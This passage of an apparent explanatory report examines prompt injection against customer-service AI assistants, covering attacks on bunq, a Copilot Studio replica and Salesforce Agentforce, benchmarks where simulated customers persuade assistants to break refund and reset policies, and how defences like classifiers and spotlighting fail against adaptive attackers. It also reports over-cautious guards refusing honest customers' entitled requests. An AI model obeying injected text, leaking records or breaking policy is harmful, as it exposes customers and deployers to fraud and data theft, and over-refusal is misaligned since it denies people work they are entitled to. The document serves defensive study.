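The assistant then read the attacker's text in the transfer's description and asked the customer to confirm her identity again. This message appeared inside the bank's app, where customers expect genuine security requests. It could also mention her real transactions, which the sender of an ordinary phishing email would not know.

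These assistants can read transactions, account details and product documents, and some can also use tools. The demonstration used only the assistant's ability to read and reply. To profit, the attacker would still have needed the customer to act on the message, for example by entering her login details where it directed her.

An authorisation check would not have helped, because the customer was logged in and asked to see her own transactions. bunq did not effectively limit how a stranger's text could shape the assistant's reply. It had filters, and Vissers and Van hamme show one catching a crude injection with high confidence. But their attack text got through because it resembled ordinary transaction data when the filter examined it alone.

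The firm and the bank discussed several fixes: giving the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in replies and monitoring the assistant for unusual output. Vissers and Van hamme report that they tested the measures bunq adopted and that these resolved the problem, but they do not attribute the result to any single measure.

This account comes entirely from Blue41, which tested the assistant and sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. That is a reason for caution about how serious the flaw was and how well the repairs work. The basic mechanism is easier to believe because it follows from how assistants read retrieved text, and because Blue41 would be taking a risk by publishing a false account of a named bank that it presents as a client. Still, one controlled demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against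 customers who phrase questions in their own way.

### A replica built with Copilot Studio

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey & Co had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without writing code. The agent read requests that arrived in an inbox, looked up the client's earlier projects and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant, without needing employee approval for any step.

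*AgentFlayer*, a two-part report from the research team at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes an attack on a simplified replica with the same basic job. The replica could read a file that matched customer accounts to support representatives, look up records in the customer database and send email. Any message to its inbox triggered it.

The attackers wrote to that inbox as outsiders. Their first emails made the agent reply with the names of its files and tools. The attackers used those names in further emails, and the agent sent back the whole file of representatives, then dozens of customer records, as many as fitted into one message. According to Zenity Labs, no human had to click on anything. The file had only about ten rows, but the researchers found that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time.

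The attack needed all three of the replica's broad permissions. Anyone could start the agent, it could look up any customer's records whoever had written, and it could email any address. Only the first is hard to avoid in customer service. Zenity Labs advises builders to specify which addresses may trigger an agent, but a company cannot list its future customers, and senders can forge their addresses. The other two were broader than the job required, since an agent that forwards requests to colleagues does not need to email strangers, and one client's request rarely requires other clients' records.

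Zenity Labs reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid the researchers $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail, but the researchers concluded from their own tests that it was mainly a filter that recognises injections. Their original emails stopped working, but they expect differently worded ones to succeed. The filter also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so a message that gets through can do as much damage as before.

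Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that the replica was connected to a sandbox, a test copy of the Salesforce customer database, so no real records leaked. The researchers built the replica from what Microsoft had shown publicly, so McKinsey's own agent may have had restrictions that the video didn't include. The demonstration still shows that such a design was unsafe on that platform in early 2025.

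Security companies also have an interest in alarming results. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) says many such reports are overhyped but calls this one sobering. Microsoft's response is stronger evidence, because the company had good reason to dispute the finding but confirmed it and paid for it. Researchers at Tenable, another security company, got a similar result. Their *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes a simple injection that made an agent break its core instruction and disclose several customers' records.

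### A sales form that reached an internal assistant

Salesforce, which sells customer databases, offers a website form called Web-to-Lead, where people interested in a company's product can leave their details. Whatever a visitor types becomes a record in that company's database. AI agents built on Agentforce, another Salesforce product, can work with those records on behalf of staff, so a stranger's text can reach an assistant that the stranger never sees.

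On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack it had demonstrated by this route. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the researchers submitted a form containing an injection. When an agent later processed the new record during normal work, it searched the customer database for company names and deal sizes and sent them out of the company. The attacker needed no login, and staff did not have to click anything. The researchers noted that they could have requested anything else the agent's search tool could reach, including contacts.

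*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* ("The 'SalesBleed' vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce") reports that the same flaws also let an outsider make the agent post phishing messages to Slack, the workplace chat service (三村, 2026). Employees would then have received the attacker's text from their own company's assistant, much as bunq's customer received it from her bank.

An agent handling one new enquiry could query the records of existing customers, which that task hardly requires. Salesforce removed links to web addresses it had not approved, to stop data leaving through them, but the researchers found a way around this safeguard. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the safeguard on 18 August.

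Salesforce had dealt with a very similar problem a year earlier. In July 2025 another security company, Noma Security, reported an attack called ForcedLeak that entered through the same type of form. It received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Salesforce said its patches prevented agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Both repairs blocked a route for sending data out, but neither, as reported, stopped the same agent from both reading text written by strangers and searching widely across the customer database, and within a year researchers had found another way to get data out.

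In both the Copilot Studio case and SalesBleed, a company with a commercial interest demonstrated the attack, and the platform's owner accepted the finding. But the SalesBleed researchers attacked features that Salesforce supplies to its customers, so their result depends less on a single imitation of one company's agent. A real company's losses would depend on which records its agent could search.

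### Which checks were missing

The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Case | Who wrote the text, and where | What the assistant could reach | Missing check | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2026 (real abuse) | Intruders, in the support chat | Password resets for other people's accounts | Does this email address belong to this account? | Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links and promised to repair the check |
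| bunq, 2026 (demonstration) | A stranger, in a transfer description | The customer's transactions and its own replies to her | What may a stranger's text cause the assistant to tell a customer? | bunq adopted measures that the testers found effective |
| Copilot Studio replica, 2025 (demonstration) | An outsider, by email | A staff file, the customer database and outgoing email | Whose records does this request need, and who may receive them? | Microsoft apparently added a filter |
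| Salesforce Agentforce, 2026 (demonstration) | An outsider, in a public sales form | The customer database, web links and Slack | Which records does this enquiry need, and where may data go? | Salesforce repaired its control on web links |

In each of these cases, the attacker used a channel that the company had deliberately opened to the public, and did not break into the company's systems. The assistant, or the software behind it, already had the access that the attacker lacked.

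Some of the missing checks would be easier to program than others. Instagram's only has to test whether an address matches the account, regardless of how the request is worded. For the Copilot Studio replica and Agentforce, someone must first decide what the job involves. An agent that routes a client's request needs some customer records, and the builder has to specify which ones before software can block access to the others. After that, the check is as mechanical as Instagram's.

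bunq's is the hardest, because the harm lay in what the reply said. Software can easily refuse to show one customer another customer's transactions, but it is much harder to specify which sentences a bank's assistant must never produce. Part of the problem is still mechanical, since the bank can control which links a reply may contain. A message without any link could still tell the customer to phone a number or transfer money, and a rule about links would not catch it.

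The repairs also differ in what they depend on. If Meta applies its address check to every request, it will hold however persuasive the intruder is. Microsoft's filter, if Zenity Labs is right about it, depends on recognising the next attacker's wording. Salesforce's control lies between the two. It ignores wording and checks where data is going, but it failed once because it didn't cover every route by which data could leave. An engineer can at least list those routes and test them, which nobody can do for every way of wording an email.

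### How often does this happen?

Four cases cannot show how common such attacks are. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many assistants are in use, what access they have and how many people try to misuse them. Mitchell relays a warning from Zenity that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar injections, but that figure does not measure how many attacks took place.

Published demonstrations also exaggerate how easily assistants fail, because security researchers seldom report attacks that didn't work. The demonstrations may overrepresent large platforms, where one finding affects many companies and attracts attention.

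Real abuse, by contrast, is underreported, because companies rarely announce it unless they have to. The number of Instagram victims is public because Meta had to notify state authorities about a data breach. A shop that pays improper refunds usually has no such duty, and it may never connect the losses to its assistant. A bank customer who enters her password on a fake page may report an ordinary phishing attack, unaware that it began with a transfer description.

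Meta's experience suggests that detection is slow. By its account, the abuse had gone on for more than six weeks before it noticed, and by then instructions were circulating on Telegram and intruders were defacing prominent people's accounts. Intruders who only wanted to read private messages would have had good reason to be quieter. So the small number of recorded incidents noted by Infosecurity Magazine could mean that few people attack assistants, or that few deployers notice the attacks.

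Any count also depends on what it includes. A chatbot that mistakenly promises a customer a discount can cost its deployer money with no attacker involved, so it counts as a chatbot failure but not as an attack. Whether to count the Instagram case as prompt injection, which Willison doubts, makes a larger difference because that case accounts for all of the victims in these four cases (up to 20,225).

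## How often do customers talk an assistant out of its rules?

Incident records have large gaps, but researchers who stage attacks know how many attempts there were and how each one ended. In customer service tests, the attacker is usually the customer, who uses persuasion such as a plausible story, a claim that somebody already approved the request, or persistence. Such attacks fit the definition of direct injection better than the Instagram case does, because the model breaks an explicit rule from its deployer at the customer's request.

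### How the tests work

τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of airline and retail service, set the pattern for these tests. One language model plays the customer. It has a script with a name, an order number and a goal, and it writes each message in reply to the assistant's last one. The assistant has a written company policy, working tools and the database of a fictional company. Afterwards the researchers compare the database with the state it should be in, so a polite refusal earns nothing if the refund went out anyway.

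*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a simulated shop with 33 tools. Its 17 hand-written attacks each cover a different family of scenarios, such as late returns, missing items or password resets, and each aims at something the policy expressly forbids. The simulated customer cannot see the policy or the tools, so it has to find the limits by asking, and it changes its approach when the assistant refuses. If every approach fails, it settles for something the policy allows, if there is such an option.

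In one scenario, a customer returning a gift wants the refund as a new gift card, sent to a new email address. The policy forbids this without prior approval but allows a refund to a gift card already on her account, and she eventually accepts that. In a matching honest task, the same customer asks for the permitted refund from the start.

The researchers started with these 17 attacks and 23 honest tasks. They expanded them to 2,852 tasks, of which 2,024 are attacks, by changing names, orders, tone and pace, and by combining tasks. The figure of 2,024 overstates the variety of the attacks, because they all derive from the same 17.

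### Failure rates in a simulated shop

In the basic version, with a polite customer, the attacks caused a failure in 39.3 per cent of conversations on average across six models. This figure includes more than the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches her goal, because TACT-Bench also counts a failure when the assistant resists the attack but doesn't complete the permitted request. The table separates the two kinds of failure. All figures are percentages, and the two kinds add up to the total apart from rounding.

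| Model | All failures | Prohibited action | Permitted request left undone | Honest tasks completed | All failures when an honest task came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 87.0 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 88.4 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 94.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2 | 6.0 | 22.1 | 94.5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 35.9 | 12.4 | 23.5 | 96.6 | 50.6 |
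| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 95.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 39.3 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 92.7 | 56.3 |

The models took a prohibited action in 6 to 25 per cent of conversations, but they all left the permitted request undone in about a fifth. For a deployer worried about improper refunds, the relevant average is 17.3 per cent rather than 39.3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the three tested here.

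The results also depend heavily on the rule. When customers tried to return goods after the deadline, the three models with downloadable weights (the first three in the table) failed in 89 to 100 per cent of cases, and the other three never failed.

The average failure rate was 93 per cent in the scenario that combined a new recovery email address with a password reset. Claude Opus 4.8 failed every time in that scenario and in the one where customers wanted a refund without returning the goods, for a total of 14 failures. It took only nine prohibited actions in the whole basic test, so at least five of those failures came from not carrying out permitted requests. The simulated shop's software, much like Meta's, would send a reset link to any address the model supplied, so the written policy was the only safeguard.

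The average is imprecise because the attacks came from just 17 families. Hashemi Rad and colleagues allowed for the similarity of attacks within a family and calculated a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 55 per cent for the overall failure rate. The rate also depends on the attacker's preparation. A simulated customer with the same goal and facts but no prepared strategy caused failures in 20 per cent of conversations, about half the rate of one with a prepared strategy.

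### An honest request before the attack

In another version of the test, the customer first makes an unrelated, legitimate request. She might ask the shop to let an approved relative collect an order, and then ask it to move a gift card balance to a new email address. The first request does not authorise the second, but the average failure rate still rose by 17 percentage points, to 56.3 per cent, and by at least 14 points for every model.

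Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute this to trust built up by the completed task. They also tested two other explanations. The first is that models follow the policy less reliably in long conversations, but attacks spread over equally long conversations without an honest task caused no such rise. The second is that the model no longer takes the policy into account by the time the attack begins. When the researchers sent two of the models the whole policy again just before the attack, the failure rate was 51.3 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent without the reminder.

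These controls make length and forgetting unlikely causes, but they don't show directly that the model became more trusting. The rise was very uneven. Failures rose from 7 to 91 per cent for promotional credits and from 33 to 96 per cent for disputes over trade-in values, but fell slightly for late returns. Differences between the scripts may explain part of the rise, because a language model wrote the combined scripts and their customer records, whereas the basic attacks used hand-written scripts with the details changed. The breakdown by kind of failure covers only the basic attacks, so some of the additional failures may be permitted requests that the model failed to carry out.

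An attacker can make an honest request with almost no effort. A deployer should not relax a rule because the customer has been pleasant and the conversation has gone well so far.

### What the customer knows, and how often she tries

The attacker in an earlier benchmark, τ-break, has read the policy. Nakash, Kour and colleagues built the benchmark for *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). They ran τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with an assistant that had no policy and kept the 20 in which the customer's request would break a rule. They added 30 retail tasks by introducing a rule that customers must prove their identity. An attack succeeds only if the assistant takes the forbidden action the attacker wanted, so τ-break measures a true attack success rate.

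Its attacker, CRAFT, consists of several language models. One picks out the rules that matter for the request, others plan what the customer should claim and leave unsaid, and another holds the conversation. With GPT-4o as both attacker and assistant, CRAFT succeeded in 70 per cent of airline attempts, compared with 42.5 per cent for a simulated customer who made the same requests without any strategy. Without the part that analyses the policy, CRAFT's success rate fell to 55 per cent.

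Knowing the rules therefore helps an attacker considerably. A shop normally publishes its returns policy but can keep its fraud checks private. TACT-Bench is closer to an attack on private rules, and τ-break is closer to an attack on published ones, so a deployer has reason to consider both.

Nakash and colleagues ran each task four times and estimated the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

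1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task in which one run out of four succeeded, this gives 25 per cent for one try, 50 per cent for two and 100 per cent for four. Averaged over the airline tasks, CRAFT's rate against GPT-4o rose from 70 per cent with one try to 85 per cent with four. Against Qwen2.5 it rose from 80 to 100 per cent, which means that every task failed at least once. CRAFT did not learn from one try to the next, as a real customer could.

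The identity rule in the retail tasks held much better than the airline rules. CRAFT got past it in 2.5 per cent of single attempts against GPT-4o and 31.7 per cent against Qwen2.5. This is probably because the airline rules have exceptions that a customer can falsely claim, such as illness or insurance, while the retail assistant had a tool that could verify the customer's identity.

Nakash and colleagues also tried reminding the assistant of the relevant rules before each reply. This lowered the success rate for single attempts, but with four tries CRAFT still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average across five models. All five models are now old, and the benchmark has only 50 tasks. τ-break is good evidence that knowing the policy and trying repeatedly help an attacker, but not of how often current models would break their rules.

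### One reply and no tools

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) covers more kinds of business in less depth. Its benchmark tests five models with 100 attack scripts for ten services, including airlines, banks, hotels and health portals. The assistant has no tools and writes only one reply. Two language models score that reply from 0 to 5 for how fully it gives the attacker what she wants, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack.

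Success rates were highest for airline support (about 56 per cent) and hotels (about 28 per cent), and lowest for property, health care and second-hand sales (between 2 and 6 per cent). Adjusted for the service and the judge, the rates by model were 26.5 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5 for GPT-5, 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.1.

This design measures only how readily a model makes an improper promise, not whether a refund would follow or whether a model that refuses at first would later give in to a persistent customer. It uses only about ten scripts per service, and Zhang warns against treating the ranking as universal. The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the models tested, although both ranked the types of attack in the same order.

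GPT-4o gave way in 8.5 per cent of Zhang's tests, 2.5 per cent of τ-break's retail attempts and 70 per cent of its airline attempts. The rate depends on the rule, the attacker's preparation and what the researchers count as giving way, so there is evidently no single figure for a model that a deployer could look up before choosing it.

In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) ran 107 attacks against assistants in a simulated bank with 698 policy documents. Four models handled between 49.5 and 64.5 per cent of the attacks safely. The other attacks did not all end in theft, because to be counted as safe, an assistant also had to meet requirements such as recognising the fraud and giving the right reason when it passed a case to staff.

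The hardest cases involved money mules, people who move money for criminals through their own accounts. A mule may have passed every identity check. No model handled more than two of the nine mule cases safely. To handle other attacks safely, the model had to remember what the customer had said earlier. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but not after she has admitted that the money belongs to someone else.

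In these tests the assistant received the relevant policy documents. When one model had to find them itself, the share of tests it handled safely fell from 64.5 to 51 per cent. Pai and Xian, who work for the software company LeanMCP, call the results preliminary. They ran each attack once, and the same small model played the fraudster and graded the outcome.

All the tests with full conversations rely on simulated customers, who behave differently from real people. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, note that simulated customers tend to be too cooperative and that repeated runs mostly retrace likely conversations. They saved conversations partway through and resumed them with a different customer reply. For the same number of conversations, this exposed about a fifth more failures per unit of text the assistant produced.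 These were ordinary service failures, but tests of attacks could also miss unusual conversations.

Simulated attackers can also be more persistent than most real customers, so the rates could be too high or too low. The choice of model to play the customer mattered less in TACT-Bench. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues replaced that model in tests of three assistants, failure rates fell by 1 to 5 points. None of these experiments can show how many real customers try to manipulate an assistant.

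### Does suspicion harm honest customers?

An assistant that resists every story will also turn away customers whose stories are true. Someone who has lost access to her email account, for example, may sound like a thief. A test that contains only attacks cannot detect this harm, and an assistant that refuses everyone could score well on it. The FraudBench results have this limitation because the runs included no honest customers.

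TACT-Bench addresses the problem with a paired score. An assistant gets credit for an attack only if it handles the attack safely and explicitly refuses the forbidden part. The credit equals the share of matching honest tasks it completed, and the score is the average credit over all attacks. The following invented example uses four attacks on a shoe shop.

| Attack | Safe and explicit refusal? | Matching honest tasks completed | Credit |
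|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after the deadline | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Refund to a new gift card | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Password reset to a new address | Yes | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Free replacement pair | No | 1 of 1 | 0 |

The assistant refused three of the four attacks (75 per cent), but its paired score is 1.75 divided by 4, or about 44 per cent. An assistant that refused everyone would score zero. The actual scores ranged from 43 per cent for Mistral-Large-3 to 66 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

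The results for the six models don't support the objection. The three that took the fewest prohibited actions also completed the most honest tasks. But more capable models may be better at both, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a deployer makes a given model more cautious.

Two defences provide more direct evidence, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues added them to the same six models. Tool-Guard is ordinary code, written from the shop's policy, that checks each proposed change against the database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard is a second language model that reads the policy and the conversation, then approves or blocks each change. When either defence blocks a change, it tells the assistant why, so that the assistant can continue with something permitted.

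| | No defence | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures under attack | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Permitted requests left undone | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Honest tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Paired score | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

The two defences reduced overall failures by only 8 to 9 points, which Hashemi Rad and colleagues call limited protection. Both at least halved the number of prohibited actions, but neither reduced the number of permitted requests left undone, which make up most of the remaining failures.

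Tool-Guard affected honest customers far less than Policy-Guard did. It intervened in 32 of 1,242 honest conversations, and every action it blocked was one that the task did not authorise. Policy-Guard intervened in 307. Often it only delayed a proper action until the assistant had completed a step such as asking for confirmation, but in 101 conversations it never approved an action the customer was entitled to, and 100 of those conversations ended in failure. Policy-Guard's small gain in the paired score is well within the margin of error.

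The objection therefore applies to Policy-Guard but not to Tool-Guard, probably because code checks facts, such as whether an approval exists on the account, that don't depend on how the customer sounds. A model that judges the conversation has to distinguish honest customers from liars who have prepared the same story. However, code misses violations that show only in the conversation, and it let slightly more prohibited actions through. The researchers also wrote Tool-Guard for the policy they were testing, and a real shop's rules may be harder to put into code.

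Attempts at persuasion may also lead assistants to leave permitted requests undone. This matters because plenty of real customers ask for an exception, argue about it and then accept the ordinary refund. With no defence, the assistants failed about 7 per cent of honest tasks, but after an attempt at persuasion they left the permitted request undone in 22 per cent of conversations. The comparison is rough because the tasks are not identical. Some of the 22 per cent may be conversations that the assistant handed to a human colleague, since TACT-Bench counts these as failures if the permitted request remains undone. A shop might be content with a handover if somebody is available to answer.

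## How far can model training and filters be relied on?

Policy-Guard, the second model that checked each change in the TACT-Bench tests, is one of many defences that depend on a model recognising an attack from its text. Some change how the assistant's own model treats what it reads, while others run separately and inspect its inputs or outputs. Deployers tend to encounter these defences first because the model's maker builds them in or a security company sells them as a service.

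### Ranking instructions and marking data

Developers can train a model to follow instructions from some sources over others. They train it on conversations in which, for example, a tool result contradicts the system prompt, and reward it for following the system prompt. The result is called an instruction hierarchy, and the ranking of roles in OpenAI's gpt-oss format is one example. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training a model to give more weight to text whose position or markers identify it as trusted.

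In the shoe shop, the ranking helps when a customer tells the assistant to drop a rule in the system prompt, but much less when she lies. If the system prompt allows late refunds for faulty shoes and she falsely says hers are faulty, her message doesn't conflict with the system prompt, so the ranking doesn't help.

Even when instructions conflict, models only tend to follow the ranking. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in which existing attack texts scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every attack succeeded. Nobody had adapted those texts to the defence. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, which probably explains part of this result.

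Data marking needs no model training. The deployer's software adds special markers that separate trusted passages from untrusted ones, as in a version called spotlighting, and the system prompt explains what the markers mean. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the real task comes last. Both methods add only a few tokens. A shop can mark reviews and delivery notes as data, but not the customer's own messages, because those are supposed to direct the assistant.

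With either method, the likely problem is that the model ignores information it should have used, such as a courier's note that the parcel is with a neighbour. The customer then gets a worse answer, but because neither method blocks customers outright, the deployer has no refusals to count.

### Classifiers and blocklists

A classifier here is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. An input classifier checks messages and retrieved documents before the main model reads them, and an output classifier checks each reply before it is sent and each tool request before it runs. If either flags something, the software typically sends a standard refusal. Some Anthropic products use both, with one layer inspecting tool results before the model acts on them and another blocking tool requests that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

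A simpler filter is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or web addresses that the software refuses. It is fast, and staff can see exactly why it blocked something, but it catches only what somebody has thought to list. It also ignores meaning, so it could easily block a customer who writes "please ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived".

Classifiers and blocklists turn away more honest customers than the other defences do, and the number depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are attacks. A classifier that catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other messages will flag about 109 messages, of which 100 come from honest customers. If the errors fall at random, a customer who sends ten messages has almost a 10 per cent chance of having at least one blocked. A deployer can make the classifier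 less strict, but it will then miss more attacks.

A vendor's headline score may not show any of this. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, a detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks for telling attacks from harmless text. It missed 69 per cent of attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them after a simple adaptation by the attacker. They also cite OWASP's warning that a language model used as a guard can itself be vulnerable to injection.

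Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of different kinds and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Those that worked only on the text were fast but did not protect robustly against more sophisticated injections.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Researchers have usually tested defences such as model training and filters against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. For most of the twelve, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero.

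The researchers attacked each defence separately, using whichever method seemed most likely to work against it. They used three kinds of automated attack, all of which revise the attack text based on how earlier versions performed, and an online competition with more than 500 people. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks.

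| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and marking of the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
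| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign was 2 per cent. The last two defences in the table, Data Sentinel and MELON, are detectors. Data Sentinel gives a model a small secret task alongside the suspect text and flags the text if it distracts the model from the task. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request. If the assistant tries to use the same tools again, the instruction to use them presumably came from the retrieved text.

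Nasr and colleagues give a different reason why each main kind of defence failed. A carefully worded prompt can block a fixed set of attacks, but they found no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with such a prompt and those that worked without it. Training on a fixed set of attacks did not generalise to new ones. The same happened in earlier research on image recognition, where only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave real resistance. The classifiers could not have caught many of the successful texts without also flagging far more harmless text, and they already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

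These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers kept each defence's own kind of test. StruQ's test checks only whether an attacker can make the model print a set phrase, which is much less than obtaining an improper refund. Some of the automated attackers also had information that no customer would get, such as the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. But the human participants had only limited information, and as a group they succeeded in every scenario they were given. On a selected subset, the automated search had a success rate of 69 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the humans.

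The authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result. The result also agrees with earlier work. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent.

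The result is stronger evidence against the usual way of testing defences than against defences in general. Nasr and colleagues point out that even if testers try hard to break a defence and fail, they haven't proved it robust. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, although stacking several together did not stop their own attacks.

### What developers report for current models

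The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made their models much harder to inject. Most of the evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains several tests. The company has since released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

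The first test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try prompt injection against leading models. It selected 1,804 attacks from the entries that had worked on several models, covering 37 scenarios such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 9.2 per cent of cases against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-performing model from another company, and in 24 to 53 per cent against most others.

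For a shop, the tool-use scenarios are the most relevant, and in those Fable 5.1's attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 0.0 per cent. Most of the successful attacks came when the model operated a computer through its screen. The comparison between companies is rough because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with a particular set of safeguards and other companies' models through whatever service their makers offered.

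These are again fixed attacks, and such figures go out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate after fifteen attempts as 2.0 per cent. The September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model. By then Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios, which probably accounts for most of the rise, though it had also changed how other models stand in for Opus 5 on some requests.

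A second test gives the attacker more freedom. Shade, an automated attacker also made by Gray Swan, was trained against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows its results against Fable 5.1 and those of a stronger version of Shade, which was trained for longer on more varied attacks. The probes are Anthropic's filters on incoming tool results.

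| Attacker and safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Shade, the stronger attacker, breached all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 even with the probes on. The Decoder had reported that attacks on the same model failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. Both results can be true because the attackers were not equally prepared. In the September version of the browser test, people prepared the attacks against an older model and nobody revised them for the new one, whereas Shade had practised on the same scenarios it later attacked. A model can therefore look almost immune or almost defenceless depending on how well the attacker has prepared. Coding is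 also very different from customer service, so neither figure can be applied to a shop's assistant.

In the coding test, Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in hacking passed some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without probes, all the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because a classifier chose which requests to pass on. Still, a shop that sends easy questions to a cheaper model should test that model too.

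Other developers' reports are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that even their injection tests differed. Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to other services.

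Independent researchers have tried to compare models on the same test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could adjust its approach after each reply, but the defending model treated every message as a new conversation. Success rates ranged from 0 to 1 per cent on the first message and from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent over fifteen rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant overall, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Claude and only 7 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4. A deployer therefore can't rely on an overall ranking to pick the safer model for a particular job.

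### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

All these figures depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were well below what this formula predicts. After a hundred attempts, the figure was 63 per cent rather than 99. Newer models have overtaken these figures, which are now useful mainly because they cover so many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to coding tasks, probably wrongly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* traces them to a Gray Swan benchmark that also covered other companies' models, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use separately from its coding tests.

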